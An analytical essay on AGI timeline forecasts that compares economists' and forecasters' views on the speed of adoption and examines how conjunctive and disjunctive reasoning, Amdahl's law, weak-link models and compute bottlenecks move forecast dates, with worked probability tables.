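Most of this disagreement is about capability rather than adoption. Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years, which leaves only five years for the economy to respond. His essay on multi-decade timelines gives 20 years, which would leave more time. Barnett expected sufficient capabilities in 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner, so he allowed almost no delay before growth reached 5%.

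Barnett separates the clocks more sharply for growth of 30% a year. Even with cheap AI as good as humans at everything, he was only 70–80% sure that such growth would follow. At 75%, growth reaches even odds only when the chance that the capability exists has reached

0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 67%.

His median date for 30% growth is therefore the date by which he is two-thirds sure of the capability, plus any delay in adoption. He put that date 20 years away or slightly more. A newspaper could quote this figure as his timeline and make him sound years more sceptical about AI than he is.

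### Three forecasts from one person

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) gives one forecast for when AGI will arrive and separate forecasts for what follows it.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI: AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Diffusion gap: from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
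| Superhuman gap: from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

Adding Alexander's median of 10 years for diffusion to his median AGI date of 2034 puts AI in half of knowledge-work jobs in about 2044. The true median is probably somewhat later, because medians don't add exactly and these distributions are so lopsided. If Alexander came to believe that diffusion takes 30 years, this date would move to about 2064, but his AGI date would stay at 2034.

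He bases his estimate of ten years on a rough comparison with personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way he has looked at. Regulation accounts for almost all the probability he gives to a gap longer than ten years, though he notes that it has delayed even Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years.

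Alexander also concludes that AI will usually become superhuman before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. His medians alone don't guarantee this, but if the two gaps are independent and roughly lognormal, his numbers imply a chance of about 64%. The order matters because he expects a superintelligent AI to be very good at organising its own adoption, which would shorten the diffusion gap.

He thought Epoch AI's late timelines depended mostly on slow economic adoption, then added a note that someone from Epoch had told him otherwise. Erdil's answers in the debate support the correction.

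### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic adoption of AI to take decades. They divide the path from an advance in AI to its economic effects into four stages. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, which use software as the example.

| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
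| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much users gain | Poor reliability, and the "last mile" between a model and a useful product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

For the first limit, they cite an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years. This is suggestive, but the analysis concerns how new ideas replace old ones, and AI has advanced rapidly for most of a decade on a single design, the transformer.

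The second limit has better evidence behind it. Narayanan's team at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. In a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he reported that accuracy had risen sharply over that period, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time. An agent with 70% accuracy might always complete the same 70% of tasks, which a firm could then hand over. If it instead failed at random on any task three times in ten, the firm could not safely hand over any of them. Narayanan found that the agent benchmarks his team examined did not distinguish between these two cases.

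Safety concerns slow early adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project quotes their example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

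They expect adaptation to be the slowest stage, and electricity is their main precedent. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The gains came once they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it and lay out the factory around the work. They also had to train and hire people differently. Narayanan says this took 40 years. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman that Paul David had found a delay of 30 to 40 years between the first electric motors of the 1880s and big gains in productivity. According to *Faster, Please!*, David's 1990 paper used electrification to explain the slow returns from computers.

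The gains from steam power were also slow to arrive. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% more productive each year adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth.

These precedents are good evidence that reorganisation takes decades when people have to work out the new arrangement themselves. They are weaker evidence about AGI because, unlike an electric motor, it could study a factory and suggest a better layout.

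### When building AGI depends on using it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to delay the development of AI as well, because they think development needs feedback from use. In their account, each early stage can advance only with what people learn in the later ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes this as the main contrast with *AI 2027*, in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation.

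They argue that models have already learned much of what they can from the internet, so they must now learn by doing. In a game such as chess, a program can play itself millions of times in a few hours. But a self-driving car has to learn on real roads, and its developers can put more cars on the road only after the previous version has proved safe. Each improvement allows wider use, which supplies better data for the next improvement. With cars, this loop has taken over two decades. To gain new scientific and social knowledge, AI may need to experiment on people or institutions, and societies will not allow anyone to scale up those experiments quickly.

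A simple model shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose AGI requires *n* rounds of improvement, each with *L* years of laboratory work and *D* years of deployment. The total wait is

*n* × (*L* + *D*).

The table uses ten rounds and takes one year of laboratory work per round as today's pace.

| Deployment needed in each round | Laboratory work at today's pace | Laboratory work ten times faster |
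|---|---|---|
| Two years | 30 years | 21 years |
| One year | 20 years | 11 years |
| None | 10 years | 1 year |

Automating research saves nine years in every row, but AGI arrives within a year only if no deployment is needed. Someone who believes the top row can accept strong claims about automated research and still have a long timeline. The numbers are invented, and the important unknown is how many of the rounds require deployment in the outside world. Mathematics and programming seem to need very few such rounds, while medicine and management probably need many more.

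The AI Futures Project objects to the car example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The two decades therefore reflect how inefficiently past systems learned, and the project sees no reason why future AI should not learn from as little data as a person, or less.

This is a stronger reply to the claim about learning than to the claim about safety. However quickly an AI learned, a firm needs to see it complete about 30,000 jobs without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that it makes one in fewer than one job in 10,000. But thousands of copies could complete 30,000 office jobs in days. The test takes years only where trials are slow or dangerous, as with drugs.

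### The argument for fast adoption

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions, connect the tool to its systems and train its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot just types a question. Language models fit into existing work much as a new assistant would, because they are so general and in some ways so like people.

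Alexander takes this further for AGI. A company that adopted computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialised software. AGI could do that work itself, so a firm might sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next. It could even plan how to train the human staff.

In his keynote, Narayanan rejects the idea of AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers, because drop-in replacement failed with electricity. The opposing argument is that AGI would differ from electricity because it could learn a firm's habits and help change them. Whether that is right depends on learning on the job, one of the missing capabilities on which forecasters already disagree. Someone who thinks AI is a few years, rather than decades, from learning a job the way a new employee does has a reason to expect both AGI and its economic adoption sooner.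 This one belief may partly explain why people's views on AGI and on adoption seem to agree.

Even an AI that learned perfectly would face licensing rules, liability and resistance from colleagues. But the dates in *AI 2027* depend mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, rather than by most of the economy. AI companies can use a new model at once because they face little regulation and know their own products well. The heavy spending on agents by OpenAI's own researchers fits this part of the argument. The AI Futures Project then expects superintelligent AI to help with the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. That last step is the most speculative, since a regulator may well become more cautious when a very persuasive AI asks it to relax the rules.

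### What the adoption figures measure

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this debate "surreal", because each side grows more certain as more evidence arrives.

| Finding | Period | Named by | View it fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product; PCs reached 20% in three years | 2024 | AI Futures Project | Fast adoption |
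| This use came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours | 2024 | *AI as Normal Technology* | Slow adoption |
| Lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year | 2024 | AI Futures Project | Fast adoption |
| Doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% | 2023–2024 | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* | Slow adoption |
| Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a "thinking" model on a given day, almost a year after release | 2025 | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* | Slow adoption |
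| OpenAI's revenue was on course to triple to about $12 billion | 2025 | Erdil and Barnett | Fast adoption |

The findings that suggest fast adoption are based on numbers of users or amounts of money, while those that suggest slow adoption are based on hours of use or particular uses. They can both be true, because many people have tried AI but, a year or two ago, most of them did little of their work with it. The wording of a survey also matters. The table's figure for doctors is 12%, but the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Figures that far apart are very unlikely to describe the same behaviour in the same population.

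AI's share of work hours can be small and still be growing fast. Going from 2% of hours to 50% takes 4.6 doublings, which is less than five years if the share doubles every year and about 14 years if it doubles every three. One survey can't distinguish between these rates.

The figure for thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having access to a technology and using it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Some of the apparent slowness in human behaviour is evidently due to a fault in the product, which a company can fix with one release.

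Narayanan also says that machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. This is evidence against the idea that a capable AI quickly eliminates an occupation. It is weaker evidence about the speed of adoption, because translators may have adopted AI and found more to translate.

### What would undo the framework

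Narayanan and Kapoor advise that no single model release, good or bad, should change anyone's mind about their thesis. This makes sense for their view of how long offices and laws will take to change, because a better model is little evidence about that. The advice is harder to defend for their view that AGI needs decades of feedback from deployment. If AI became good at messy, unfamiliar work through laboratory training alone, that would be evidence against this view. Narayanan seems to accept something like this, since his own test is a personal assistant that works out of the box.

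In the July keynote he said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the effects of AI very different from those of the past. He takes the companies' plans for this seriously but thinks the term covers two very different achievements. The first is an AI that proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated search for better settings, which researchers have had for years. The second is an AI that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mostly with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency.

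He then separates four achievements that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. In his view, none of them implies any of the others. A self-improving AI, for example, would still need clinical trials to prove that a drug works, and these often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. He agrees that AGI is already here if the term means AI with the potential to transform the economy. On that definition only adoption remains, and he thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement, as firms deal with reliability, tacit knowledge and regulation.

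It is less clear which discontinuity would prove him wrong. He names recursive self-improvement as the leading candidate, but he also says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. These statements can both be true if the discontinuity is an AI that can also remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. It would have to learn a profession's tacit knowledge, fit itself into a firm's systems and earn enough trust for regulators to let it work. Alexander expects AGI to do much of this. Early signs, which benchmarks don't measure, would be that firms need less time to put a new agent to work and fewer people to supervise it.

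## Why settling one condition moves a forecast so little

Some AGI forecasts are conjunctive, meaning that several conditions must all hold, such as reliable agents, learning on the job and years of feedback from real use. Others are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, such as larger training runs, more reinforcement learning or automated research. People usually argue about one condition or route at a time, and settling that argument often changes the overall forecast very little in either case.

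### When every condition must hold

Take four independent conditions with chances of 90%, 80%, 50% and 40% of holding by 2035. The chance that all of them hold is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14.4%.

If evidence shows that one condition will hold, the forecaster divides the total by that condition's previous chance. If the evidence shows that it will fail, the total falls to zero. The last column of the table gives the average size of these two changes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

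| Condition settled | Forecast if it holds | Forecast if it fails | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (90%) | 16% | 0% | 3 points |
| Second (80%) | 18% | 0% | 6 points |
| Third (50%) | 29% | 0% | 14 points |
| Fourth (40%) | 36% | 0% | 17 points |

The fourth condition limits the forecast most, and by this measure it matters six times as much as the first. Proving the first condition beyond doubt would raise the forecast by less than two points. Many arguments about scaling have a similarly small effect. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that capabilities may keep advancing rapidly, so another year of rapid advances gives them little reason to change their view.

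The same is true of dates, because AGI arrives only when the last condition is met. If the four conditions are met in 2027, 2029, 2034 and 2042, AGI arrives in 2042. A breakthrough that met the first three tomorrow would not change that date.

### When one route is enough

Now take three independent routes to AGI, each with a 50% chance of succeeding by 2035. AGI fails to arrive only if all three fail, so its chance is

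1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

Suppose there are three independent routes to AGI, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87.5%. A sceptic who proves that one route is a dead end lowers this to 75%, and closing a second route lowers it to 50%. Abram Demski uses similar reasoning when he responds to the long list of AI's shortcomings by arguing that researchers can keep trying until something works. Refuting any one approach does little to weaken his argument because researchers can still try others.

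People with long timelines and people with short ones can therefore both lose an argument and keep their overall view, for opposite reasons. If the person at 14.4% concedes the first condition and the person at 87.5% gives up a route, they move to 16% and 75%, which are still 59 percentage points apart.

### When conditions depend on one another

These calculations assume that the conditions are independent, but they seldom are. An AI that learned on the job would probably also become more reliable. In the extreme case, the three likelier conditions hold whenever the least likely one does, and the chance that all four hold is 40% instead of 14.4%. Proving the third condition would then raise the forecast to 80%, and proving the fourth would raise it to 100%.

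Dependence has the opposite effect on a forecast with several routes. If all three succeed or fail together, the chance of AGI is 50% instead of 87.5%, and closing one route closes them all. In both cases, a single finding becomes far more informative when the conditions share a cause. Somebody who believes that AI lacks one general ability, from which the others would follow, ought to change their forecast a great deal if AI gains it. (The next section considers beliefs that are signs of one underlying view.)

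Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. If rapid progress frightens governments into restricting AI, technical success lowers the chance of political permission, and the chance of meeting all the conditions can fall below 14.4%.

### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known conjunctive forecast. It was written for an essay contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%. Both men worked in AI, Ted Sanders at OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer running AI products at the drug company GSK.

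The forecast is the probability that, by 2043, companies will have deployed at scale AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. The second column gives the chance of each step if the earlier ones have succeeded. The third column shows what the overall probability would be if that step alone were certain.

| Step | Chance | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
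| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.7% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% | 0.9% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.4% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
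| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

The main constraint is the cost of running the AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and that today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve by no more than a hundredfold in 15 years. AGI would therefore be cheap enough only if it needed about a thousandth of the computation they estimated for a brain.

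Erdil's calculation about remote work assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, at least 100,000 times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. On his figure, today's hardware would already be about as cost-efficient as a brain. If that persuaded them to raise their probability for this step from 16% to 80%, their overall probability would still be only 2%, so conceding the most important argument in their essay would barely change its conclusion.

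Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten equally likely steps would each need a 79% chance to give a combined probability of 10%, and a 92% chance to give 45%. The geometric mean of their own ten estimates is 58%.

The forecast also depends heavily on its definition of AGI. If the AI only had to do cognitive work, at any price and in any quantity, the steps on cost, robots and production would drop out, and the remaining seven would give a probability of 9%. The AI might not need to learn faster than a person either, since one copy could learn a job slowly and pass the result to all the others. Removing that step as well raises the probability to 23%. These figures are rough, because the chances of regulation or war would differ for an AI that was still expensive, but they suggest that much of the difference between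 this forecast and others comes from how each defines the event.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to an error that is easy to make in such estimates. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance was 0.5⁶, or about 2%, but he won the nomination the following year.

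*The multiple stage fallacy* reproduces Yudkowsky's explanation of the error. When forecasters estimate a late stage, they have to imagine that every earlier stage has succeeded and ask what they would then believe. Someone who had watched Trump survive three stages would have learned that he was a much stronger candidate than they had thought, but Silver was probably still using his view from before the race. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule find it hard to revise their beliefs enough for a world they are only imagining.

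Another cause is reluctance to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Both numbers might have sounded overconfident on their own. A forecaster who refuses to go that high can make anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. The third cause is treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

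One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The diagnosis is still a useful checklist, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had checked two of its items. They said they had kept their steps general enough to allow for different routes, and that their conditional estimates often differed from their unconditional ones. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster. They also assumed it would have more regulation and a greater risk of war, so conditioning lowered some of their estimates.

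Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's defence is sound but limited, and some steps still look too independent of the earlier ones. The robot step assumes that the world already has AI that learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour. They agree that such AI would probably speed up robotics, yet they put the chance of good, cheap robots at only 60%.

Leaving out steps also produces misleading forecasts. Multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid, and a single overall estimate still depends on every condition. If AGI has five requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all five is 33%. A forecaster who considers only three of them will estimate 51%.

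*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing routes to success can inflate a forecast, just as listing requirements deflates one. If ten independent routes each have a 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 80%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 40%. Few people can tell a 15% chance from a 5% chance by intuition. The routes may also overlap, in which case the forecaster counts the same possibility twice.

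A long list of conditions is therefore more useful for finding the one that most limits the forecast than for producing a final number. Readers of the ten-step estimate have much more reason to argue about the cost of running AI than about economic depressions.

### Amdahl's law

A condition can also hold only partly. AI research might never stop completely for lack of some input, yet its slowest part can still limit the whole. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this effect in 1967, for programs that run partly on many processors at once. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes *S* times faster:

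*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If AI speeds up 80% of research tenfold, research as a whole runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster. A hundredfold speed-up makes it 4.8 times faster, and no speed-up of that 80% alone could make it more than 5 times faster. Extending the hundredfold speed-up to 90% of the work would help far more, making research 9.2 times faster.

This may explain why Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubled. The two figures are consistent if AI sped up about 55% of the work twelvefold and did not affect the rest. In that case, making AI faster at the same tasks could not raise the overall speed-up above 2.2 times. Employees may well have exaggerated. If the true factor was 4, AI sped up two-thirds of the work, and the ceiling would be 3 times. In either case, further acceleration depends mostly on AI taking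 over new parts of the job.

### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that a shortage in one part of the work can't be made up elsewhere. Economists use a more flexible version, often called a weak-link model. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that even extensive automation may not cause explosive growth, because the essential tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth. As machines make some goods plentiful and cheap, a growing share of spending goes to what machines can't yet do. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later applied the idea to automating both research and production, and found that growth accelerates only slowly, even when machines do most tasks.

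The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At 0 it doesn't help at all, and above 1 the inputs replace each other easily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that a company could do with unlimited computing power, if AI can perform a share *α* of the tasks and *L* is the amount of human labour:

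maximum = *L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)), for *σ* below 1.

At *σ* = 0, this ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. The table shows the formula's results for three published assumptions about *σ*. The first is from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and the second is the AI Futures Project's assumption for coding. The third is from GATE, a model of AI and economic growth by the research group Epoch AI, and covers tasks in the whole economy. Each entry is a multiple of what people could do without AI.

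| Share of tasks automated | *σ* = 0 (METR) | *σ* ≈ 0.33 (AI Futures Project) | *σ* ≈ 0.61 (GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 11 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 350 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 120,000 |

Two people can agree that AI will automate 80% of research and still differ twelvefold on the most it could achieve. The largest values for that maximum are only theoretical, because research capacity also can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour.

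Epoch AI's work with the GATE model suggests that weak links may restrain economic growth less than many economists expect. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then added investor uncertainty to the model, stopped displaced workers from moving to other tasks, and assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value they create. With these changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

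This evidence is weaker than it looks. With its default settings, the model predicts $25 trillion of global investment in AI in 2025 and 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. A simulation that overstates investment so badly may also overstate how easily the economy overcomes bottlenecks.

### Whether computing power can replace researchers

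AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If each test takes a large training run, a company with a million automated researchers and no spare chips gains very little from adding a million more. The expectation that automated research will bring AGI soon therefore depends partly on how well labour and computing power can replace each other.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a first attempt to estimate *σ*, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on wages and research compute. In its baseline version, the two were strong substitutes, so AI could keep speeding up research without a matching increase in chips. A second version accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models and put *σ* close to 0, which means extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips. Which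 result applies depends on whether the experiments that matter have to be as large as the newest models. Good data was also scarce, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

Estimates from 2026 lie between these extremes. METR's simple model sets *σ* at 1 and gives labour 12–35% of the weight in producing research. If compute stays fixed and labour and compute together have constant returns, a hundredfold increase in labour then multiplies research output by between

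100^0.12 ≈ 1.7 and 100^0.35 ≈ 5.

The AI Futures Project's median value for *σ* is slightly lower, at about 0.87. Eli Lifland explained that with a value of 1, unlimited compute could bring unlimited progress with the same number of researchers, which he found implausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate possible shortages, along with human labour and data. Relieving one shortage may leave progress limited by another.

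Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI research is fully automated, software would progress at 2 to 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. That range runs from a modest speedup to a decade of progress in about four months.

Labour's share is disputed, but according to METR, changing it hardly moves the date of automation in its model, because the supplies of chips and automated labour are both growing quickly. The share matters more for what happens afterwards, when automated researchers become plentiful much faster than chips do.

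### Which assumption moves the date most

Several groups have built all these factors into computer models, which makes it possible to change one assumption and see how far the date moves. METR's model has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Project's. Its equation for progress in software efficiency, *E*, is

rate of change of *E* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*a* × *C*^*c* × *E*^(1 − *β*).

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. As AI automates more tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain, so *L* / (1 − *f*) grows. The exponents *a* and *c* set the returns to labour and compute, and a higher *β* means each further improvement is harder to find.

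The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Only two assumptions delay it much. One is *β*, and even a high value of 0.9 moves the date only to about 2034. The other is how much better AI must become to take over more of the work. METR's range for the efficiency gain needed to go from 50% to 73% automation is about 4-fold to 67-fold, and the date stays before 2036 for gains of up to 37-fold. A later date needs high values for both. No single unfavorable value within METR's ranges delays the date by decades, so the model behaves like a forecast with several routes.

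One parameter in the AI Futures Project's model has far more influence. It sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. METR notes that changing it can move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The effect depends on the other settings. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo reports that replacing his accelerating trend with a steady one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but that also using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the date back to 2030.

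A worked example shows why this parameter has so much power. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*) months.

The table starts from METR's figure of 16 hours, with a first doubling that takes four months. It compares targets of one and 100 working years because Kokotajlo says he is unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would need a horizon of 100 years.

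| Each doubling takes | Wait for a one-year horizon | Wait for a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 months | 30 months |
| The same time | 28 months | 54 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 38 months | 106 months |

In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever the target. If AGI turns out to need a horizon a hundred times longer, the forecast date moves back by nine months in that row and by almost six years in the last. The importance of one question can therefore depend on the answer to another, and two forecasters may sincerely disagree about which question matters most.

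GATE has a similar control, the "FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing some tasks to doing all of them. Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) names it as the main influence on the speed of automation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each extra factor of ten in the gap adds about a year.

According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give an AGI date of 2034. Epoch AI reports in its announcement of *GATE* (2025) that even cautious settings produce enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But the model assumes that AI can eventually do every task, given enough compute and innovation, and Epoch AI says that the model's outputs are not its own forecasts.

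The structure of a model can affect its forecast more than its parameter estimates do. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in late 2025, the forecast date for a "superhuman coder" became about five years later. Revised parameter estimates accounted for about one of those years. Two came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from counting the compute that experiments use. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes an earlier round of corrections that moved one version's median by more than two years.

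By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had three ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on AI companies' revenue. It found that all three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Discrediting time horizons would now leave the other two methods in place. But the three methods aren't independent. They all feed into the same model, and the same few people chose the settings. Those people concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

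METR's note concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. People with long timelines mostly expect some kind of wall, so this exception leaves out the main point in dispute. Varying the model's settings can't test for a wall, because under every setting, more effective compute keeps automating more research.

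Take a sceptic who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the right structure. If it does, the sceptic accepts the model's 90% chance of AGI by 2036, and if not, they give 5%. Their forecast is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 31%.

Better data that raised the model's own figure from 90% to 99% would raise the sceptic's forecast to only 33%. Doubling the sceptic's trust in the model's structure to 60% would instead raise the forecast to 56%. A good record of past predictions could justify that trust, but METR's note expresses doubt that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

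## How the other beliefs hold a forecast in place

A belief can affect a forecast without being a condition for AGI or a route to it. For instance, someone who thinks general learning is enough for intelligence has a reason to expect AGI early. If they hold several such beliefs, they can give up one and stay nearly as confident, because the others still support the same date.

### Five beliefs and two possible worlds

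Take a forecaster who considers only two possibilities: a "short" world, in which AGI arrives around 2030, and a "long" one, in which it arrives around 2060. They start at even odds and then become convinced of five things:

- More computing power will keep producing more capable systems.
- Intelligence is a matter of how well a system performs, whatever its method.
- General learning can supply nearly everything a mind needs.
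- AI will gain the abilities it lacks within a few years.
- Developers can build AGI with little feedback from real-world use.

Suppose each of these beliefs has a 75% chance of being true in the short world and a 25% chance in the long one. Each is then three times as likely in the short world, and its opposite is three times as likely in the long world. If the beliefs are independent signs of which world we are in, all five give odds of 3⁵, or 243 to 1, in favour of the short world. Reversing one belief replaces a factor of 3 with a factor of 1/3, so it divides the odds by nine.

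| Beliefs reversed | Odds of the short world | Chance of the short world | Expected date | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 2030 | 2030 |
| One | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 2031 | 2030 |
| Two | 3 to 1 | 75% | 2037.5 | 2030 |
| Three | 1 to 3 | 25% | 2052.5 | 2060 |
| Four | 1 to 27 | 3.6% | 2059 | 2060 |
| Five | 1 to 243 | 0.4% | 2060 | 2060 |

The first reversal moves the expected date by about a year and the third moves it by fifteen, although the three findings are equally strong. The median doesn't move until the third reversal, when it jumps by thirty years. A real forecast covers many dates, so its median would move more smoothly. Anyone who saw only this forecaster's median would think the forecaster had ignored two good arguments and then accepted a third that was no better. The forecaster might well say the third argument was the one that changed their mind.

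The table shows the same pattern for sceptics. Someone who believes the opposite of all five forecasts AGI in 2060, and changing their mind about one belief brings that date forward by about a year.

Part of the effect comes from measuring belief in percentages, as the philosopher of science Jon Dorling (1982) explains in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. The chance of being wrong triples when a belief falls from 95% to 85%, just as it does when a belief falls from 75% to 25%, though the first fall looks small and the second enormous. The forecaster's first reversal makes the long world almost nine times more likely, raising its chance from 0.4% to 3.6%. Somebody planning for a late arrival should care about that increase, even though the forecast date has hardly changed.

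Critics also often show only that the forecaster had no good grounds for a belief, without showing that the opposite is true. The belief then drops out of the count, and the chance of the short world falls to 98.8%. Two such successes lower the chance as much as one reversal.

### When the beliefs overlap

People's beliefs about AGI are seldom independent evidence of when it will arrive. Kokotajlo expects AI to learn on the job by 2028 largely because he expects automated research to bring the necessary inventions forward. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the missing abilities to take a long time partly because they think developers need feedback from real use. In both cases one belief rests on the other, so counting both as evidence about the date would count the same reason twice.

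The next table shows what happens if the forecaster's five beliefs provide only three independent signs, or only one. Each sign is still three times as likely in the short world.

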